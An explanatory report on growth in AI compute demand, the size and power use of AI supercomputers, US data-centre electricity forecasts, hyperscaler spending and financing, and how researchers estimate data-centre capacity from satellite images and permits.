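# Demand for AI compute, large AI supercomputers and data-centre electricity: the 2024 build-out and what followed

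## Compute, electric power and the situation in 2024

Artificial intelligence systems such as chatbots and coding assistants run on specialised chips. Companies install these by the thousand in data centres, large buildings that supply computers with electricity, cooling and network links. In AI, "compute" means both the calculations used to build or run a model and the hardware capacity to do them. Since about 2010, developers have used several times more compute each year to train their most notable models, and the chips' electricity use has also grown. By 2024 the largest sites needed as much power as a small city. Electricity companies in the United States, which had seen hardly any growth in demand since the mid-2000s, began to plan for large increases.

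### Compute, chips and clusters

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, as defined in Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025). Training a recent frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes about 10^26 FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) by Nikita Ostrovsky of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI. If every person on Earth did one of these calculations each second, they would need about 400 million years to finish.

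FLOP measures an amount of work, as kilometres measure the length of a journey. FLOP/s, the number of operations done each second, measures speed. The leading AI chip of 2024 was Nvidia's H100. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put a system of 200,000 H100s and closely related H200s at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which comes to about 10^15 for each chip. That is a theoretical peak. In practice chips spend part of their time idle while data arrive from memory or from other chips, and large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of the peak, a share that engineers call utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, combines these quantities in a simple formula:

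training compute = number of chips × running time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

ImageGPT's developers reported that training the 2020 image model took about 2,500 chip-days on an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one twelve-thousandth of a recent frontier run. Developers want so many chips at once because a single H100 at 40% utilisation would take about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, while 100,000 of them would take 29 days.

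Outsiders often don't know which chips a developer used or for how long, but they can still estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. A language model consists of numbers called parameters, which are adjusted during training, and it learns from text split into small pieces called tokens. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work backwards through the model and correct it. Total training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, multiplied by the number of passes if the model goes through the data more than once. Epoch AI prefers this method when enough details are available, because it doesn't require guessing utilisation.

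By the criteria of Pilz and colleagues, an AI chip has circuits dedicated to multiplying large grids of numbers, supports the short number formats common in AI, and has memory fast enough to keep those circuits supplied with data. An ordinary processor could do the same arithmetic, but far more slowly. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are all AI chips. Their speeds differ, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, counting a chip with twice the FLOP/s of an H100 as two.

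An AI supercomputer, or cluster, is a large number of AI chips networked together on one campus and able to train large models. Pilz and colleagues count only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The definition requires a single campus because the chips must constantly exchange and synchronise data during training and, as Lynette Bye explains in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, this is easier when they are close together. Two distant campuses joined by optical fibre would count as two clusters under this definition, even if a company trained one model across both.

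Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for its users. A chatbot reply takes roughly 10^14 FLOP, by Ostrovsky's figures, so about a trillion replies use as much compute as one frontier training run. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, so a thousand replies to each of them would reach that total. The final training run is only the last step of development, and companies use many times as much compute on experiments and on models that they never release. A figure for "the compute used to train" a model therefore leaves out most of the computing its developer did. For the electricity supply, training and inference differ in practice in their timing and location. A training run keeps a whole cluster working on one task for weeks, whereas inference consists of separate requests, which a company can distribute over many sites and which rise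 and fall with the number of people using the model.

### Power, energy and what a site draws

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy, measured in watt-hours, is the amount it uses over time. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion, according to *Measuring electricity* by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The yearly consumption of an industry or a country is usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh), or trillions of watt-hours.

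A data centre that draws 100 MW continuously uses 0.876 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. At the 29 kWh a day that Ostrovsky gives for an average American household, that would supply about 83,000 homes. It is also about one five-thousandth of the 4,430 TWh that the United States generated in 2025 (Peterson, 2026, *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again*). These comparisons explain much of the disagreement about whether data centres use a lot of electricity, since one site can be a very large customer for its local utility while using a tiny share of national generation.

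Real sites do not draw their maximum power all year. Connection capacity is the most power that a site may take from the grid, and operators usually ask for well above their average use to leave room for peaks, spare equipment and expansion. If the 100 MW in the example were the connection capacity and the site drew half of it on average, its yearly use would fall to 0.438 TWh. The assumed utilisation matters just as much when analysts convert an estimate of energy into an estimate of capacity. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) assumed an average utilisation of 50% for this conversion in the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced for the US government. At that rate, each terawatt-hour a year corresponds to 0.23 GW of capacity, compared with 0.11 GW at full utilisation.

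This is utilisation of electrical capacity, which has little to do with the 30–50% of their theoretical arithmetic rate that chips achieve during training. A chip that completes 40% of its theoretical operations may draw much more than 40% of its maximum power, because it also uses electricity to move data and while it waits. Servers, the computers that hold the chips, draw some power even when idle. Shehabi and colleagues note that servers rarely, if ever, draw their rated power, the figure on the specification sheet. Rated power is the sum of every component's maximum, which electricians use to size the wiring safely.

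Between the chip and the grid connection there are further layers. IT power is what all the computing equipment draws, and the AI chips account for only part of it. Eight H100s at 700 watts each draw 5.6 kilowatts, but the Nvidia server that houses them has a rating of 10.2 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and the losses in electrical equipment. The standard measure of this last addition is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

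PUE = energy used by the whole data centre ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that every watt-hour reached the computers. At a PUE of 1.2, a site with 100 MW of IT power draws 120 MW in all. Operators in a 2026 survey reported an average of 1.52, while new, large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). Epoch AI assumes 1.08 for AI training hardware in 2025, based on Google's disclosures.

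PUE leaves out the efficiency of the computing equipment itself, as Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich (2024) point out in *Strategic Industries Surging*, a study of US electricity demand by the consultancy Grid Strategies. An operator who replaced every chip with one that did the same work on half the power could halve the site's electricity use without changing its PUE. Headline figures are also hard to compare, because "a 100 MW data centre" may refer to IT power, facility power or connection capacity. At the average PUE in the survey, 100 MW of IT power implies 152 MW of facility power. A data centre with on-site generation (its own power plants) can use more power than its grid connection allows, or operate without a grid connection.

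### Flat demand and the turn of 2024

For most of the twentieth century, American utilities expected demand to rise every year. According to Wilson and colleagues, average annual growth was 8.8% in the 1950s and still 3.0% in the 1980s, but fell to 0.7% in the 2000s and 0.6% in the 2010s. The American Public Power Association, citing the EIA, dates the flat stretch from 2005 to 2020. The EIA (2025) explains in *After more than a decade of little change* that population and the economy kept growing in those years, but more efficient equipment and a shift from manufacturing towards services, which tend to need less energy, offset their effect on electricity use.

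Data centres went through a similar period on a smaller scale. According to Shehabi and colleagues, their electricity consumption roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, then levelled off, and was about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016. Digital services expanded enormously, but companies were moving their computing from their own server rooms to large shared facilities, where operators cooled the machines more efficiently and kept them busier. Newer servers also wasted less power when idle. From 2017 these savings no longer offset the growth in demand. The number of servers was rising again, and there were now enough GPU servers for AI to raise total consumption noticeably.

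During the long period of flat demand, the electricity industry developed habits suited to slow growth. Wilson and colleagues point out that a new data centre may need only one or two years to connect to the grid, while a new power plant can take more than four years and long-distance transmission lines even longer. This mismatch did little harm while demand was flat.

On 2 September 2024 Elon Musk announced that the AI company xAI had brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Tennessee, online in 122 days, as Fortune (2024) reported. On 20 September the power company Constellation (2024) announced a 20-year contract with Microsoft that would allow it to restart a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 14 October Google and the reactor developer Kairos Power (2024) signed an agreement for a series of small nuclear plants, totalling 500 MW, by 2035. On 16 October Amazon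 announced deals to support small reactors in two states, according to S&P Global's *Amazon signs deals to help spur new small nuclear reactors in Virginia, Washington* (2024). In December Wilson and colleagues calculated that forecasts of five-year growth in US peak demand had risen from 23 GW to 128 GW within two years. On 20 December the Department of Energy published an estimate by Shehabi and colleagues that, in Berkeley Lab's summary, data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7–12% by 2028.

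Forecasts filed with the federal energy regulator accounted for 67 GW of the 128 GW, up from 39 GW a year earlier, Utility Dive (2024) reported. The other 61 GW came from preliminary updates by utilities and regional planners, and some of the increase only corrected an incomplete forecast from the year before. Factories added to the total as well as data centres. Shehabi and colleagues also advise caution because utilities have a record of overestimating future demand. Electricity use did start growing again, however. US consumption rose by 2% in 2024, according to the EIA (2025), and Peterson reports that generation rose by a further 2.8% in 2025. Data centres were not the only cause, since sales to homes also grew by 2.2% in 2025. The 2025 edition of the same survey, listed among Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports*, forecasts 166 GW of growth by 2030.

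Technology companies were planning sites far larger than any they had built. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly took 30 MW, Bye writes, while Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering a single facility of 1 to 5 GW for 2028. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta are the main hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centres. Most of the gigawatt proposals were still in planning or waiting for permits.

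Demand for compute leads AI developers and hyperscalers to build larger clusters, which they must power from the grid or with on-site generation. Their choice affects other customers' bills, the reliability of the grid and air quality near the power plants. The clusters' power use also matters for AI governance, because a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is difficult to hide. Governments might be able to locate such clusters, count their chips and apply rules such as compute thresholds, which impose legal duties on models or clusters above a set amount of compute.

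## Why the demand for AI compute keeps growing

AI developers need compute for the final training runs of the models they release, for the research that comes before those runs, and for inference. The final runs take the smallest share. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total computing capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its data centres had about 0.2 GW of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold in two years, to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

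### Final training runs and the research behind them

Epoch AI estimated in May 2024 that the compute used to train notable AI models had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. It counted models as notable if they had many citations or users, set records or mattered historically. The central estimate was 4.1 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For frontier models, defined as the ten largest at any time, the factor was 5.3 a year over the whole period but only about 4.2 after 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed because early experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so developers could enlarge them quickly, whereas runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. The post-2018 frontier estimate falls to 3.3 if it includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that spent most of their compute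 on simulated games.

The range has fitted later models fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. Developers have published little about their closed models since early 2025, so outsiders cannot say with much confidence whether the trend has continued.

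Developers keep making their training runs larger because larger runs have produced better models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that greater scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. Developers get the extra compute by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Better chips provide only part of the extra compute, and the cost of training grows by about 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

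Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much developers spend on final runs compared with the experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models that precede them. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6%. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those accounts with the estimated cost of the models each company had released, using this conversion:

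cost of a run = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $225 million on H100-class chips at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The final runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Across the three companies, total research and development compute spending was roughly four to ten times the cost of the final runs.

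These shares are rough. One family of video models makes up much of MiniMax's total, and without it the company's share drops to about 12%. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Still, only a very large error in these estimates would make final runs the main expense.

### Inference, from short answers to agents

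According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development (R&D). In 2024, more went to R&D than to inference. If final training runs still took about a tenth of R&D compute in 2025, they used around 5% of the company's total.

Analysts measure the volume of inference by the number of tokens that models read and write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide, or about 5 billion a second, and reports that both this total and Google's own count have been growing about tenfold a year. Much of the recent growth comes from agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing software. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or more than 20 million per person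 per day. This is more than anyone reads or types, and most of it is text that agents feed back to the model.

Reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer, and agents call a model repeatedly, often with long files and the results of earlier steps attached. Long inputs slow the chips down for two reasons. The model relates every token to those before it, so part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the input's length. It also stores results for each token and must fetch them from memory for every new token it writes. Epoch AI calculated that if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, they could generate about 20 billion tokens a second in reply to inputs of 8,000 tokens. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, they could generate only 500 million a second.

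Agents also use far more energy than chatbots. In July 2026, Ostrovsky estimated that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. An average American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. *How much electricity does AI consume?*, by the data researcher Hannah Ritchie, gives the companies' own lower figures of 0.24 Wh for a typical Gemini query and 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT. Agents use several to tens of watt-hours per task for the chips alone, and up to twice that with cooling and other equipment. In Ritchie's example, a heavy user gives an agent 24 tasks a day at 100 Wh each, for a total of 2.4 kWh, which is about the energy used by one tumble dryer cycle or 4,000 short chatbot exchanges.

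Chatbot queries account for very little of the electricity used for AI. Ritchie points out that ten billion queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, while AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025. Final training runs also account for little, since Grok 4's reportedly took 0.31 TWh. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI that people use without asking for it, in search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation. Estimates of who uses the chips support this explanation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta run large recommendation systems on many of the chips that their AI laboratories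 don't use. The experiments that Denain and Wu counted must also account for some of the remaining electricity, but companies do not publish a breakdown.

### Why efficiency has not cut the total

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Efficiency gains reduce total compute only if the number and size of tasks together grow more slowly than efficiency improves.

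In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underneath R1, at about $5.6 million, far less than investors believed American developers were spending. Investors worried that the industry might need far fewer chips if good models were that cheap, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. But the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, that work cost several times as much as the final runs.

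Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that people would use much more AI as it became cheaper, and referred to the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons had argued that more efficient steam engines raised Britain's coal consumption, because manufacturers found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this a rebound effect. It increases total consumption only if demand is sensitive enough to price, with a price elasticity greater than one. Suppose that the compute needed for a task and the task's price both fall to a tenth. Total compute then halves if people run five times as many tasks, and doubles if they run twenty times as many.

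This argument could fail in several ways. The number of questions people want to ask may be limited. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with an AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume today. Customers may also decide that a small, cheap model is good enough. OpenAI cut the prices of two recent models after corporate customers moved tasks to cheaper Chinese ones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. More efficient training methods could also save compute, but only if developers don't train more capable models instead. So far developers have mostly used the savings to build better models, and Ostrovsky judges that growth in model size has outweighed the gains in efficiency.

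Demand for AI compute kept growing after January 2025, contrary to what the investors who sold had expected. According to the IEA, major model providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold within a year. By April 2026, usage was rising faster than costs were falling, and record spending still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. This is probably the best single piece of evidence, because a surplus of chips would have pushed the price down.

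Efficiency did not necessarily cause the growth. Models also became more capable, and customers were paying for coding agents that had barely existed when DeepSeek released R1. Three times as many users, each doing the same tasks for a tenth of the energy, would have used 70% less electricity for inference. But the IEA finds that newer uses such as video generation, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. Efficiency and new uses are hard to separate, though, because an agent that reads millions of tokens to fix a piece of software makes sense only if tokens are cheap.

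Epoch AI expects demand to outpace supply. It estimates that, at a fixed model size, the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows 3.4-fold a year. Token use grows roughly tenfold. However, token counts combine small and large models, and falling prices account for some of the increase. More efficient small models can also take over work from large ones. Supply for agents may also have grown faster than the estimate. Capacity for agentic inference rose 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

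### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in use if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. The chips that Epoch AI tracks would draw over 10 GW, not counting servers and cooling, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

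Epoch AI estimates that this stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of it. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will gradually slow towards the same rate.

Higher spending and better chips together account for the current growth in AI compute, a factor of about 2.5 a year. The largest technology companies increase their capital expenditure, the money they put into long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, by about 70% a year. Each dollar spent on AI chips also buys about 49% more performance than a year earlier, and multiplying the two increases (1.7 × 1.49) gives the factor of 2.5.

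The IEA puts the capital expenditure of the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise another 75% in 2026, to around $700 billion. Five of them now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production. They spent $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly on trend, and would spend $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027 if the trend continued, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Wall Street analysts raised their 2026 forecast from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, as The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* reports. In the United States, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

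### Whether revenue and lenders can keep up

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Companies therefore need nearly all of the money before they earn anything from the site. Until recently the hyperscalers could pay from the cash their other businesses brought in. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle had grown by 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow had grown by 23%. At those rates, capital expenditure would match cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's capital expenditure already exceeded its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not reach that level until 2028.

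The date is an extrapolation, and it ranges from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026 depending on which quarter the calculation starts from. Companies can pass it without making a loss, partly because accountants spread the cost of a building or server over its useful life, and all five remain profitable. After that date, however, further growth depends on savings, borrowing or new shares. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion in the year to March 2025 to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon and Nvidia have sold bonds. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, describes a general shift among the five towards debt, share sales and leasing.

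Sceptics doubt that revenue will ever justify this spending. The combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by an average of 16.5% in 2025 while their capital expenditure grew by 60%, according to Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026). David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia calculated that the industry would need $600 billion in annual revenue to justify its infrastructure. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, puts actual AI revenue at perhaps $50–100 billion. He adds that if the cost of inference keeps falling as fast as it has, today's chips may lose their value before their owners have written them off.

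Futuriom's comparison includes the revenue of large, slower-growing businesses such as Amazon's shops, so it is a poor guide to AI itself. Revenue from AI has grown very quickly. OpenAI's revenue run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the following quarter. Anthropic then took in over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026), which is more than the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute in the third quarter. In 2025 it had expected costs of about $9.7 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI is in a weaker position,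 since its loss grew faster than its sales in the quarter when Anthropic overtook it in revenue. The two companies' run rates add up to nearly $90 billion, still far below Cahn's $600 billion.

Lenders have been willing to risk money on further growth. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan, although its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing the build-out. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to a company whose only business is to buy Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and if they stop, the chip company Broadcom has promised to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of the loans. Most of those loans pay 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5% because it lacks Broadcom's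 promise and is last in line for repayment. The other $15.2 billion is paying for five data centres, where Google has agreed to support the rent if Anthropic's landlord, Fluidstack, stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for Anthropic, but it was the fastest-growing company of its size, and investors took only 13% of the chip debt without a guarantee. The guarantors also profit from selling the chips, so a slump in AI would reduce their income just as they had to pay out on the guarantees. The IEA expects the pace of construction to depend on market sentiment because companies can no longer fund the investment from their own balance sheets alone.

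Even with willing lenders, the largest developers cannot quadruple their compute every year for long. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which together was perhaps 15–20% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that a 20% share would reach about 80% within five years if their compute quadruples each year while the world's stock triples. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. To maintain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI itself speeds up economic growth dramatically. If spending levelled off, the stock of chips would still grow for years, and each new generation of chips would be more powerful than the last.

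## How large AI supercomputers have become

In January 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government research machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It had 27,648 Nvidia chips and needed 13 MW, according to Pilz and colleagues. In late November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with roughly 400 times Summit's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment could draw 1,246 MW. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

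### Growth from 2019 to 2025

Existing lists of supercomputers are of little use for tracking this growth. The best known, the Top500, ranks machines by how fast they solve linear equations in a high-precision 64-bit number format, but AI training has moved to 16-bit and 8-bit formats, which AI chips process much faster. Entry is also voluntary, and cloud companies have little reason to take a valuable machine out of service for the test. Chinese owners stopped submitting entries in 2022.

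Pilz and colleagues searched the web for announcements of AI supercomputers, one 12-day window at a time, and found over 20,000 pages. A language model extracted names and chip counts, and people then checked the candidates by hand. The resulting dataset has about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, of which 389 remained after they excluded planned systems, possible duplicates and doubtful cases. To measure growth, they fitted regressions to the 57 systems that ranked among the ten most powerful in the world when they started operating.

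| | Growth per year | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.5× | 3.5 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^20 |
| Number of AI chips | 1.6× | 27,648 | 200,000 |
| Power requirement | 2.0× | 13 MW | 300 MW |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.9× | about $200 million | about $7 billion |

The performance of large AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip contributed equally, both growing about 1.6 times a year. The performance of the largest machine in the Top500 grew only 1.45 times a year between 1994 and 2023. Power use grew more slowly than performance because new chips did about a third more calculations per watt each year. Better cooling and electrical equipment added little, as the losses there were already small.

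The largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, assuming 40% utilisation. Developers could in principle have trained much larger models on these machines, but they also needed the chips for experiments and inference.

Several of these figures are estimates. The researchers calculated the power of 85% of the systems from the number and type of chips, and they think their estimates of hardware costs are usually within a factor of three of the true costs. Owners may also announce a machine months before or after it starts running, so the dates are approximate.

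The dataset's most serious limit is that it covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage also varies by company and type of chip. The dataset includes about 43% of Meta's capacity, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It has perhaps 20–37% of all the H100s produced by 2025, but under 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Because of these gaps, the researchers don't rank companies or types of chip.

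The missing TPUs may even have included the largest system of the time. Pilz and colleagues name a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100s as the leading system of June 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had the capacity of 80,000 H100s by August 2024. Google may not have run the whole site as one cluster, but the accuracy of a growth rate for the leading systems depends on how well those systems have been identified.

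### From public laboratories to companies

Companies owned less than 40% of the computing performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, with mixed ownership making up the rest. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public systems. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of what Colossus cost.

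Uneven coverage probably doesn't explain this shift toward company ownership. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so a more complete dataset would probably give companies an even larger share. Researchers can use chips without owning them by renting from cloud companies, but most universities can't afford to rent more than a few thousand.

The United States had about 75% of the performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. These shares are less certain. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022 and then fall, but the researchers can't tell whether it did or whether they had found more of the Chinese machines from that period. The size of the gap also depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, the American systems had about five times the performance of the Chinese ones. In H100-equivalents, which take account of newer chips' faster 8-bit arithmetic,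 the United States had 850,000, nearly eight times China's 110,000, and the European Union had 50,000.

Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, once leaders in public supercomputing, had come to own only a small share of AI supercomputers. American companies already dominated cloud computing and AI development, so when AI supercomputers became commercial, most of them were American. But customers abroad can rent these machines remotely, so a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it.

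### Measuring a data centre from above

Searching for announcements misses systems that owners don't announce, so in November 2025 Epoch AI launched a database that relies mainly on satellite images and building permits. It began with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By late November 2026 the database covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. The facility power was nearly twice New York City's peak demand, although such sites typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average.

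Satellite images can reveal a large AI data centre because almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, and removing that heat takes rows of chillers or cooling towers outside the building or on its roof. Backup generators and an electrical substation also help to distinguish it from a warehouse. Researchers can sometimes find a site from only a rough location. After The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked there for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

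Once they have located a site, the researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans. They estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, then calculate power as follows, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To get facility power, the researchers multiply the result by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) ratio based on maximum power instead of energy use over time. Without better evidence, they assume 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.

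At a Google building in Omaha, for example, the images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

Permits also describe equipment before it arrives. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. Some owners disclose figures directly. The prospectus SpaceX had to file before selling its shares to the public described the first cluster at Colossus 2 as having about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes that to mean the power of the AI servers and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW. Each processor counts as about 2.5 H100s, so Epoch AI's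 *Colossus 2* lists the cluster at 278,000 H100-equivalents.

For most sites, nobody has disclosed which chips are installed. The researchers infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time, then estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs. Inferring the chip type adds a second source of error. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, lists Huawei's site at Wuhu in China with 97,000 H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026 and 53,000 five days later. The power estimate had hardly changed, but Epoch AI had decided that the buildings contained a mixture of chips, many of them weaker than the model it had assumed.

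Estimates based on cooling equipment can also be wrong. When the researchers first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external cooling, yet one can house tens of thousands of chips. Where the researchers could compare the cooling model's estimates with another figure, the estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure, but the researchers had tuned the model partly on the same data. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

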